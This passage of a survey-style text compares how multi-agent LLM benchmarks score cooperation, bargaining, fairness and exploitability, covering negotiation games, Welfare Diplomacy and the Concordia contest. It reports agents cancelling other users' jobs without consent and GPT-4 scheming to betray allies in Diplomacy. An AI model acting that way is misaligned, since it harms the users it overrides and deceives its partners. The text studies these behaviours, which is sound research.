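| Merging code | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% / 70.5% | 74.2% / 65.3% |

In the group orders, coordinators respected the special request about twice as often as teams did. The teams in these comparisons could send messages. Without messages, Opus 5's score on the computing budget fell to 7%. In the clinic, though, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%) on comparable runs. They could still read one another's notes on shared patient records.

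The gap between coordinator and team directly measures what the group loses by having separate agents. It doesn't measure selfishness alone, because a coordinator has all the information in one place as well as no rivals. Having separate agents also explains only part of the team's shortfall from the optimum. On the computing budget, the Opus 5 team fell 70 points short, while the coordinator fell 36 points short.

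Several of the causes that Paliskara and colleagues found have little to do with conflicting interests. On the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything dropped from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message was not in that agent's context when it acted. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the agents simply tried again. In the clinic, instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%, above its coordinator's score.

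Agents did come into conflict over the computing budget, where they could cancel or shrink one another's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents often did this without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because it freed the budget for more valuable jobs. Ranking by group value would therefore tend to reward the interference, though a person whose job was cancelled would hardly call it cooperation. The interference counts are less certain than the scores, because Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been consent and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

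Paliskara and colleagues also measured how evenly the outcomes were spread across users, with Jain's fairness index. If user $i$ attains $x_i$ and there are $n$ users, the index is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}$$

The fairness index equals 1 when all $n$ users do equally well and $1/n$ when one user gets everything. The researchers excluded runs in which every user got nothing, so a team could not earn a perfect fairness score by failing everyone, as GPT-4o-mini did in the fishery. They also calculated the index for the optimal plan, because completing the most valuable jobs can mean treating users unequally. Opus 5 spread outcomes more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models.

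## Bargaining: deals reached, own gain and joint gain

In bargaining, a deal requires every party's agreement. Suppose a seller would take any price above 40 for an object and a buyer would pay up to 60. If they trade at 45, the seller gains 5 compared with no deal and the buyer gains 15. Their combined gain, 20, is called the surplus.

Each party's gain therefore depends on its payoff without a deal, the $d_i$ in the formula for Nash welfare. Negotiation teachers call the option that gives this payoff the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". If the buyer could get the same object elsewhere for 50, the buyer would gain only from a price below 50, and the surplus would shrink to 10.

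An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no other possible agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. When price is the only issue, every price from 40 to 60 is Pareto-efficient, because changing it only moves money between the parties. When there are more issues, some deals are better for everyone than others. If a tenant would pay 50 a month for a parking space that costs the landlord 20, a lease without the space is inefficient, because adding the space and raising the rent by 35 would benefit both. Business schools teach students to create value and to claim a share of it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on both skills, using cases from an MBA negotiation course.

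### Two negotiators

Suppose every deal yields 100 points in total and a failed negotiation yields nothing. Agent X closes 90% of its negotiations and keeps 40 points from each deal, while Agent Y closes 50% and keeps 80. The table shows each agent's average results over all negotiations, counting failures as zero, and over completed deals only.

| | X, all talks | Y, all talks | X, deals only | Y, deals only |
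|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | 36 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Counterpart's gain | 54 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Joint gain | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Nash product | 2,160 | 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

X leads on deal rate, joint gain and Nash product, and Y leads on own gain. Leaving out failed talks increases Y's lead on own gain from 4 points to 40 and eliminates X's lead on joint gain. It can also reverse the ranking on own gain. If Y reached a deal in only 40% of its talks, it would average 32 points across all of them, fewer than X, but it would still average 80 points per deal, more than X.

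The more useful average depends on what the client loses if talks fail. For someone with a single chance to sell a house, it is the average over all talks. Someone who can move on to the next buyer without losing anything will eventually get a deal, so the average over deals reached is more useful: 80 points with Y or 40 with X.

### Early tests with two players

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, a set of three games for two players:

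- In resource exchange, one player starts with 25 Xs and 5 Ys and the other with 5 Xs and 25 Ys. Each tries to maximise its total resources.
- In the ultimatum game, one player has $100 and the two must agree on a split. Both can make counteroffers, but if they never agree, both get nothing.
- In the buying and selling game, the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's limit is 60, and neither knows the other's figure.

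The researchers ran 60 negotiations for each ordered pair of models and reported two scores. The win rate is the share of games in which a player ended up with more than its opponent, ignoring ties. The average payoff covers all games. Neither score measures joint gain. In resource exchange, no joint gain is possible if every unit counts equally, because trades leave the total at 60 units.

Win rate and average payoff rank different models first in resource exchange. When playing second, each model won most of its decisive games against the other: 76% for GPT-4 and 72% for Claude 2.1. But Claude 2.1 had the higher average payoff as second player, 2.45 against 1.38. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 sometimes gave away too much in order to diversify, for example by offering 10 Xs for 3 Ys. That trade would lose seven units, but the win rate counts a loss of seven the same as a loss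 of one.

In the ultimatum game, the researchers instructed GPT-4, as second player, to be cunning and to insult its opponent. It won 82% of decisive games, whereas without the instruction it almost never got more than half the money. Yet its average payoff stayed at around $49 because some talks now broke down. Failed talks count as ties, so they lower the average payoff but are left out of the win rate.

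In the buying and selling game, GPT-4 paid an average price of 41, which gave it 19 of the 20 points of surplus. But some of the sellers' poor results came from misinterpreting the goal. In about 20% of its games, GPT-3.5 seemed to aim for a price of exactly 40.

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reran the three games with agents that had to bargain in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. In the ultimatum game, the acceptance rate fell significantly, from 93.1% in English to 84.4% in Gujarati, but neither player's average payoff changed significantly.

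*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reported payoffs both including and excluding failed talks. In its games, two agents negotiate one or two issues for up to ten rounds, and each sees only its own payoff table. On a distributive issue their interests are opposed, as when two hungry people divide a pizza. On a compatible issue they want the same thing, such as more cheese, but have to discover this. If they fail to settle any issue, both score zero.

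The table shows four models' average payoffs when they negotiated a single compatible issue with copies of themselves. The maximum payoff is 1. Since each model plays both sides, these averages also measure joint gain.

| Model | Deal rate | Payoff, all talks | Payoff, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 75% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Cohere's Command | 60% | 0.45 | 0.78 |
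| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.57 | 0.99 |

When two copies of the same model negotiated over issues on which both wanted the same outcome, Claude 2 closed the most deals, but they were poor ones. GPT-4 had the lowest deal rate of the four models but nearly always found the best outcome when it did agree. Its lead over GPT-3.5 across all talks is within the margin of error. Against other models, GPT-4's payoff on such issues fell to 0.43 across all talks, the lowest of the five models compared, though its payoff per deal was still the highest.

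Even the deal rate depends on how a benchmark defines a deal. Davidson and colleagues recorded a "soft" agreement if the agents' private notes matched, and a "hard" one if both agents had also used a set phrase to confirm it. Across all their self-play games, Claude 2 led on soft agreements, with 61% to GPT-3.5's 46%, but GPT-3.5 led on hard ones, with 40% to Claude 2's 26%.

*Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much failed talks can affect a ranking. It used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently, and selected 44 difficult cases in which the players wanted similar things. The best possible outcomes averaged 12.48 points for the two players combined. In the table below, the last column is the third column divided by the second.

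| Players | Deal rate | Joint points, all talks | Joint points, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 11.11 | 11.6 |
| o1 | 75% | 8.82 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 7.14 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 5.70 | 11.9 |
| Humans | 68% | 6.64 | 9.7 |

Claude 3 Opus ranked last on average across all talks but first across only those that ended in a deal. With 44 cases, the differences between models in value per deal are too small to mean much, so nearly all of the gap between the models came from how often they reached a deal. Humans, by contrast, made deals that were worth less than the models' deals.

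### Six parties and one loser

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a building project. There are five issues and 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every deal, up to 100, and a minimum score it needs. After 24 turns, the party that proposed the project makes a final offer. The offer succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the party that funds the project. If it fails, each party normally gets a payoff equal to its minimum.

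The researchers also scored every proposal by its value to the agent making it (the own score) and by its average value to all six parties (the collective score). In successful runs, the own score fell over the rounds while the collective score rose.

GPT-4's final offer succeeded in 81% of runs but satisfied all six parties in only 33%. In the 48% of runs where the offer succeeded without satisfying everyone, one party got less than it would have had if the talks had failed. GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps the researchers prompted it to write out.

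Two later studies question what this success rate measures. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) found that a baseline without communication did equally well, and concluded that the benchmark does not measure negotiation between agents. It also noted that once a deal is acceptable, improving it further does not raise the score.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested more models and added three measures to detect groups that raise their total at one member's expense: the sum of the parties' scores, the product of those scores and the lowest score. As talks progressed, the lowest score and the product largely followed the sum, which the researchers took as a sign that no party was dominating.

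That conclusion is too reassuring, because all three measures can rise together while one party stays below its minimum. The success rates suggest that this happened often. The table shows results from 20 runs per model. The last row shows results for a simple program in which each party in turn adjusts the previous proposal, taking the issues in random order, until the deal meets that party's minimum.

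| Model | At least five parties satisfied | All six satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 25% |
| Simple program | 63% | 47% |

Every successful deal that Qwen2.5-72B reached left one of the six parties unsatisfied. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B succeeded less often but satisfied all six in a quarter of its runs. The simple program satisfied all six more often than any model except the two trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

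Making one party greedy sometimes raised the success rate. When the researchers instructed the environmental group to maximise its own score, the rate rose from 55% to 80% for GPT-4o mini and from 85% to 95% for Qwen2.5-72B, although the greedy party kept more for itself than before. In the original study, the same change lowered GPT-4's rate from 81% to 57%.

Which model did better also depended on the game. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of runs in the main game but in none of the runs in another game, where Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 80%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that the original scoring code lowered the proposer's minimum by 10 points and used an earlier offer when the final one was invalid. Both can inflate success rates, so GPT-4's 81% is not strictly comparable with the newer results.

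### AgenticPay's composite score

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, which has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. The markets range from one buyer and one seller to several of each. Agents see product images and negotiate price as well as terms such as delivery speed or lease length. Neither side knows how much the other values these terms, so the agents have to find out which trade-offs would benefit both.

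Let $r_b$ and $r_s$ be the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of the largest possible joint surplus. With the benchmark's settings, a deal in round $t$ scores

$$0.99^{\,t-1}\,(20 + 320\, r_b r_s)$$

The maximum score is 100, for an immediate deal that realises the whole surplus and splits it evenly. Any valid deal in the first round earns at least 20 points. Talks that reach the 20-round limit without a deal score about −2.6, as does a deal that leaves either side worse off than no deal.

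Very different deals can get the same score. If one side takes 90% of the possible surplus and the other takes 10%, the product of their shares is 0.09. The product is also 0.09 if each side gets 30% and the remaining 40% is wasted. Both deals score 48.8 in the first round, even though the first has a higher joint gain and the second gives the worse-off side more.

Liu and colleagues checked their ranking against three standard welfare measures, counting failures as zero.

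| Model | Composite (max. 100) | Nash product (max. 0.25) | Sum (max. 1) | Minimum (max. 0.5) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.075 | 0.54 | 0.148 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 0.060 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 0.064 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 0.043 | 0.35 | 0.083 | 5.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 0.044 | 0.29 | 0.085 | 8.2% |

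Gemini leads on every measure. GPT-5.4 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the composite score but behind it on the Nash product, the sum and the minimum. The researchers explain that the composite rewards GPT-5.4 for running out of time less often, and the formula supports this. Claude's higher Nash product adds a little over one point to its composite score relative to GPT-5.4's, but its additional timeouts lower it by about one point. Claude also loses some points for speed, because its talks lasted 6.6 rounds on average and GPT-5.4's lasted 4.5.

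The ranking of these two models is uncertain on both measures. Their composite scores averaged 35.4 and 34.9 over three runs, with standard deviations of about one point. Gemini's lead in Nash product is much larger, but it depends on how the benchmark values contract terms. When the researchers rescored the same contracts with diminishing returns on the terms other than price, Claude's Nash product rose to 0.071 and Gemini's fell to 0.068.

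All five models usually reached an agreement, but the average agreement realised only 57% to 67% of the possible surplus. Efficient deals were often uneven. Claude's deals were close to Pareto-efficient 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's 14.5%, but each model's deals were both efficient and reasonably even only about 8% of the time.

### When no deal is better

Some negotiations should end without a deal. If a buyer would pay at most 40 and the seller needs at least 60, any agreement leaves at least one of them worse off than no deal, but a plain deal rate would count it as a success. TERMS-Bench, from *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats these cases separately. These cases make up a third of the 1,800 price negotiations each model conducts.

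The model's opponent is a program with a hidden price limit, urgency and bargaining stance. A language model writes the program's messages but has no influence on its prices. The program never goes beyond its own limit, so when no mutually beneficial price exists, any agreement comes at the tested model's expense. TERMS-Bench reports the share of these cases that end in agreement as a separate failure rate. It does not subtract it from the main score, which covers only the cases where a good deal is possible:

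$$\text{own share over all talks} = \text{deal rate} \times \text{own share per deal}$$

Own share is the part of the surplus that the tested model keeps. The table includes seven of the 13 models and a simple rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

| Negotiator | Deal rate | Own share, all talks | Own share, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
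| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 36.3% |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Deal rates are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the newer models, but the models' own shares range from 52% to 69%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 resemble X and Y in the earlier example. GLM keeps more from each deal it closes, but Claude is slightly ahead when all talks are counted, though that lead is within the margin of error.

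The models also barely differ in how often they accept bad agreements. Twelve of the 13 never agreed when they should have walked away, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 0.17% of cases. Bad deals matter more in a commercial version of the test, where the models trade goods and are scored on total profit, so a deal that loses money directly lowers the score. GPT-4o mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed and walked away from 66% of its negotiations. It missed out on 80% of the feasible profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6.

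Scoring the main test on joint gain would produce a very different ranking. Because price is the only issue, every deal realises the whole surplus, so the share of the surplus realised across all talks equals the deal rate. Doubao and the 30% rule would tie for first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Doubao's deals split the surplus almost evenly on average, while Claude's counterpart kept about 30% of it.

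### Whose gain to score

When price is the only issue, joint gain is a poor measure of how well an agent serves its client. If the seller will accept no less than 40 and the buyer will pay no more than 60, the joint gain is 20 whether the buyer's agent agrees to 41 or 59. An agent that accepted every price within its client's limit would get a perfect score for joint gain but would do nothing to get its client a better price. Zhang and colleagues instead take the agent's own expected utility as its goal.

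Liu and colleagues defend scoring agents on joint welfare, arguing that it encourages them to create value instead of redistributing it. If both sides have agents, a better price for one client is a worse price for the other, but a good trade-off can help both. Scoring on own gain also favours agents like Y, although two copies of Y could not both keep 80 points out of 100.

AgenticPay's instructions do not match its main score. The prompts describe the buyer as "looking for a good deal" and the seller as "trying to maximize profit while being reasonable". An agent that follows these instructions skilfully may lose points for reaching a deal that is lopsided in its own favour.

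Hua and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a client loses by having a fairness-minded agent. They gave agents a step-by-step procedure for Deal or No Deal, in which the agent estimates what the other player values, then proposes the division that is best for itself among those in which neither side would prefer the other's share. The table shows the results when only one of two copies of a model used the procedure. Each cell gives the average points without the procedure, then with it.

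| Model and seat using the procedure | Its own points | Counterpart's points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first | 5.55 → 4.88 | 5.57 → 6.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second | 5.57 → 5.70 | 5.55 → 6.39 |
| GPT-4o, first | 2.80 → 3.66 | 4.38 → 6.18 |
| GPT-4o, second | 4.38 → 4.14 | 2.80 → 5.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus, first | 2.68 → 5.09 | 3.02 → 5.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus, second | 3.02 → 4.57 | 2.68 → 4.86 |

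In all six cases, the agent with the procedure earned less than its counterpart, and Hua and colleagues ask whether using it is rational if the other side may not use it. But a client should care more about the first column, where the procedure raised the agent's own points in four of the six cases. The largest increases went to Claude 3 Opus, which had failed to reach a deal in more than half of its talks without the procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already agreed 95% of the time, so it had little to gain from being more accommodating, and in the first seat its own points fell while its counterpart's rose.

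For a client, therefore, joint gain is useful mainly for diagnosing why an agent's own gain is low. If the joint gain is also low, the agent is missing deals or trade-offs that would help both sides, and if it is high, the agent is giving too much away. A client who will meet the same partners again also has reason to look beyond the agent's own gain in one negotiation, so PieArena has judges assess each model's deception and reputation as well as its deals.

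## Welfare Diplomacy: joint welfare and resistance to exploitation

In most of the bargaining tests above, a deal takes effect as soon as the parties agree. In the board game Diplomacy, players are free to break any promise they make to one another. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues built *Welfare Diplomacy* on a variant of this game and used it to measure how well a group of agents does together, and how much one or two players can gain by turning on the rest.

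### From conquest to welfare

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. The players start with 22 of the map's 34 supply centres, and the other 12 are neutral. In spring and autumn, players exchange messages and then order their armies and fleets to move. In winter they adjust their number of units, which can't exceed their number of centres. In the standard game, the first player to hold 18 centres wins.

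Welfare Diplomacy removes this victory condition and ends after a fixed number of years. Players may also keep fewer units than their centres could support, and they earn welfare points for doing so. If player $i$ has $S_{i,t}$ centres and $U_{i,t}$ units after the winter of year $t$, it earns

$$w_{i,t} = S_{i,t} - U_{i,t}$$

Each player's goal is to collect as many points as possible, regardless of the others' scores. A player with five centres and three units earns 2 points that year, and would earn 5 if it disbanded all its units.

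The group's total for the year is the number of centres that players own minus the number of units they keep. Capturing a neighbour's centre doesn't change this total, because the attacker gains what the victim loses. The group therefore does best if nobody keeps any units, but then any player who rearms can take undefended centres.

Mukobi and colleagues consider standard Diplomacy a poor test of cooperation because its single winner makes it a zero-sum game, with no joint welfare to measure. Allies gain only at other players' expense, and a skilled player will probably put much of its effort into deception. A different scoring rule, such as the square root of each player's final number of centres, would allow joint gains, but players could then take the neutral centres and do nothing more. Welfare points require them to agree on how to disarm without inviting attack.

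Research on the standard game supports the complaint. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined two dozen games between people and Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program. Cicero consistently outplayed the people through strategy, but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues score models on how long they survive, how many centres they hold and how early they win. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand constant attack, the small model Devstral won nine games out of ten instead of three.

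GPT-4 captured other players' centres much more often in the standard game than in the welfare version. In one standard game, it planned to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a surprise move. The researchers saw no such scheming in its welfare games. The rules probably explain much of the difference, but the welfare prompt also suggested that players with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband units.

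### The two metrics

The first metric is the seventh root of Nash welfare in self-play, where player $i$'s payoff $u_i$ is its average number of points per year.

The table shows what four imaginary groups would score under the rules, next to their mean number of points.

| Behaviour from the first winter on | Mean | Root Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Six players hold five centres, Italy holds four, nobody is armed | 4.86 | 4.84 |
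| The same, but Italy keeps four units | 4.29 | 0 |
| Nobody has captured anything, nobody is armed | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Everyone keeps as many units as it has centres | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the paper's optimal baseline, a program that divides the neutral centres as evenly as possible and then disbands all units. In the second row, one fully armed player reduces the score to zero even though the other six are doing well. The group in the third row gets 65% of the maximum without negotiating over any centres.

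The second metric is exploitability. The researchers replace one or two of the seven copies with an exploiter, a program designed to profit from the others' disarmament. If $C$ is the set of exploiters, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of such sets that the researchers try, the score is

$$E = \max_{C \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{i \in C} \left( u_i^{\text{exploiting}} - u_i^{\text{self-play}} \right)$$

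For each set, the formula takes the least successful exploiter's gain, then picks the set where that gain is largest. Welfare Diplomacy tested five single powers and five pairs of powers that don't border each other.

A simplified board that Mukobi and colleagues analyse shows why one needs both metrics. Six or more players each start with one centre and one unit, and each takes a neutral centre in the first year. They all keep their unit until winter $k$ and then disband it, so they earn 1 point a year before that winter and 2 points a year from then on. Over $T$ years, each player gets

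$$(k-1) + 2(T-k+1) = 2T - k + 1$$

In a ten-year game this is 20 points if everyone disarms in the first winter and 11 if everyone waits until the last. Mukobi and colleagues prove that no single player can gain by deviating in either case if the others respond by seizing the deviator's centres. Both groups therefore have an exploitability of zero, as two copies of always-defect do, but the group that stays armed until the last winter earns little more than half as much as the other.

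Nash welfare in self-play can't show whether a group would punish an attacker, because players who disarm in the first winter earn 20 points each whether or not they would ever rearm. Self-play likewise could not distinguish tit for tat from always-cooperate.

The timing of disarmament also matters. If everyone disarms with exactly two years left, a deviator can rearm, seize centres and finish one point ahead before the others can retaliate. The proof also assumes that players carry out their threats. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that players may prefer not to, because rearming to punish someone means giving up welfare points. Players therefore face a second dilemma over whether to punish, as they did in the public goods game with sanctions.

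### Joint welfare in 2023

The researchers tested six models: GPT-4, its base version (without the later training that makes it follow instructions), GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. All are now several generations old. Each turn, the scaffold gave the model the rules, the board, recent orders, the current messages and summaries of earlier ones. The model wrote private reasoning, then orders, then messages. Games lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Each model played only five games because most games used more than three million tokens.

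GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare and Claude Instant the lowest. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2 scored above a program that picks legal moves at random, so the paper's claim that most of its agents attain high welfare is too strong. The random program presumably earns points because some of its winter moves disband units.

GPT-4's games were similar. Its agents took neutral centres, soon began disbanding their units and never rearmed. More rounds of messages tended to raise Nash welfare, and removing messages lowered it significantly. The researchers also tried 11 changes to the prompt with Claude Instant, including renaming welfare points "oppression points", but none raised its score to the random program's.

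Low welfare in these games is weak evidence of unwillingness to cooperate. Llama 2 captured no additional centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding and building large numbers of units, which looks more like confusion than hostility. *Welfare Diplomacy* reports a "basic proficiency" score for each model, but this only averages the shares of outputs that are readable, orders that are legal and centres that somebody owns. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had nearly the same score. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) used a harder test of skill, in which models had to win a minimal single-player version of Diplomacy within 20 game years. Only GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 succeeded.

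### What happened when someone attacked

Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well than a program that combined two players:

1. The exploiter starts by playing as GPT-4, making peace and disarming like everyone else.
2. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, a program trained to win standard Diplomacy takes over and starts conquering.
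3. When an exploiter has captured more than ten centres, or two years remain, GPT-4 takes over again, disbands the army and collects the points.

Even a single exploiter profited at the others' expense, and GPT-4, which had the best score for joint welfare, did not deter it. Yet seven exploiters playing one another had lower Nash welfare than seven copies of GPT-4. As in a social dilemma, exploitation benefits a lone exploiter but hurts the group if everyone does it.

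The agents' writing suggests why they failed to deter attacks. In one game, Germany, the exploiter, had captured one of England's home centres. England had no units left, yet wrote that it was "heartening" to see powers such as Germany "prioritizing welfare". Austria wrote that Germany's aggression worried it, then disbanded its last unit. In another game, Turkey lost all its centres to Russia but remained optimistic about everyone's commitment to peace. The agents often failed to defend centres under obvious threat and did not organise a joint response.

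These failures involve both judgement and strategy. England misread what Germany was doing, while Austria understood the danger and still disarmed. The researchers consulted experienced Diplomacy players, who had not played this variant but thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an early agreement and stick to it, or that disbanding every unit would be an effective strategy.

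The results show that a hostile player can exploit GPT-4, the best cooperator of the six models. They don't imply that the least cooperative model is the safest. Mukobi and colleagues discuss exploitability as a weakness that the agents share, and there are good reasons not to rank models by it.

The exploitability score subtracts what the same power earns in self-play. Suppose that copies of model A earn 1 point a year each and an exploiter among them earns 3, while copies of model B earn 4 and an exploiter among them earns 5.5. Model A has the higher exploitability, 2 against 1.5. But the exploiter may have beaten A's score by disarming at the right time, without taking anything from the other players. Reporting how much the other players lose would distinguish this from actual exploitation.

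The estimates are also uncertain. The researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters and took the highest result of five, which tends to select lucky games. The paper acknowledges that its error bars cover only the variation in self-play.

Adding a second exploiter lowered the exploitability score. Together the two conquered more of the map, but they had to share it, and the formula uses only the smaller gain. If one exploiter gains 4 points a year alone, and two gain 3 and 1, exploitability falls from 4 to 1 although the total gain is still 4. A lower score with two exploiters therefore doesn't show that the group resists them better.

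### Which peace?

Even players who all want to disarm may disagree about who gets which centres first. Mukobi and colleagues show this with another simplified board, on which two players border the same neutral centre. After disarming, the player who took the centre earns 2 points a year and the other earns 1, for totals of 20 and 10 over ten years.

The researchers prove that, except in games of exactly three years, both arrangements are Pareto-efficient and no player can gain by being the only one to break either of them. But each of the two neighbours prefers the arrangement that gives it the centre. If both insist on their preferred arrangement and their units block each other for the whole game, each keeps one centre and one unit and earns nothing. To cooperate, players must agree on one of the arrangements as well as be willing to disarm.

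Nash welfare depends on whether the players settle on an arrangement but not on which neighbour gets the centre, so it can't show whether an agent bargains well for its own side. On the full map, Mukobi and colleagues expect a similar problem in the Balkans, where Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey can compete for four neutral centres. The GPT-4 agents hardly tested this. In one game, Austria said it would move towards Bulgaria but gave up the claim as soon as Turkey wanted it too. Two copies of an agent that gives way easily will avoid a deadlock, but a tougher partner might take most of the disputed centres from it.

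A newer model did divide supply centres explicitly. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) had Google's Gemma 4 31B play all seven powers. In one example game, Turkey and Austria agreed that Turkey would get Bulgaria and Greece and Austria would get Serbia and Romania. By the first winter, Austria had both its centres, but Turkey had captured only Greece. Its army had moved through Bulgaria on the way, leaving Bulgaria neutral.

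### Newer models

Mohammed and colleagues used four-year games to study translation. Three powers wrote in German, French or Arabic and the other four in English, and a separate model translated between them. In games with a single language, agents achieved higher Nash welfare when they could exchange meaningful messages than when they exchanged none or sent random ones. This agrees with the 2023 finding on communication.

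Translation affected failed orders and clashes between units more than it affected welfare. In 46 messages, the translator turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Across 75 games, these errors correlated with the number of clashes (0.34) but hardly at all with mean or Nash welfare (−0.04 and −0.03). The correlations don't prove that the errors caused the clashes, but they suggest that welfare scores can miss problems that other measures detect. The experiment included no exploiters, so it doesn't show whether Gemma 4 would resist exploitation better than GPT-4 did.

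Duffy and colleagues recently used the standard rules to compare OpenAI's o3 with Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2, in 20 games each against the same six opponents. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points higher ($p = 0.021$). With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points and not significant ($p = 0.79$). The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, standard scoring penalised restraint that Welfare Diplomacy could reward. With so few games, though, the change in o3's lead could also be due to chance.

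Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a large Qwen model during training on standard Diplomacy. The model's main reward was 1 point for each centre gained, and it lost 1 point for each centre lost. Capturing an ally's centre earned the same reward as capturing a neutral one, which might be expected to teach betrayal. The researchers tested whether the model's habit of proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers changed during training. Telling a language-model judge to look for this habit did not significantly help it distinguish early transcripts from late ones ($p = 0.653$).

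## The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia contest: individual return as a measure of cooperation

An agent can earn a high individual return by cooperating or by exploiting others, so the return alone is usually weak evidence of cooperation. The organisers of the Concordia contest tried to solve this problem through their choice of games. If an agent can do well only by finding arrangements that also benefit the other players, its own return should measure how good it is at cooperating.

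The contest took place in autumn 2024 as part of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Smith and colleagues, who analysed the results, had final entries from 25 teams. Each team submitted a scaffold, and every scaffold ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. An agent's policy was therefore

$$\pi = \text{LLM}(f(o))$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $f$ is the scaffold, which turns observations into prompts for the model. A scaffold could keep a memory, do calculations and question the model several times before acting, up to a fixed number of calls.

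Every team used the same model, Gemma, so none could gain an advantage by paying for a stronger one. The contest therefore ranks scaffolds, not models, and its results can't show whether Gemma cooperates better than another model or whether the winning scaffold would suit a stronger one. The ranking may also partly reflect programming skill. In a survey after the contest, entrants who rated themselves highly on working with open-source code tended to finish higher (a correlation of −0.95 with rank), while those who rated themselves highly on game theory tended to finish slightly lower (0.20). Only 20 teams answered the survey.

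### Five settings and a game master

| Setting | What the players do | Where their interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken (a game of who gives way first) | A contestant may gain by breaking its word |
| Pub coordination | Friends choose which pub to go to, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Each has a favourite, but all want company |
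| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants negotiate prices | A better price for one is worse for the other |
| Labour action | Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages | Those who keep working are paid and still benefit from a successful strike |
| State formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each village has to contribute, and its elder has to satisfy people at home |

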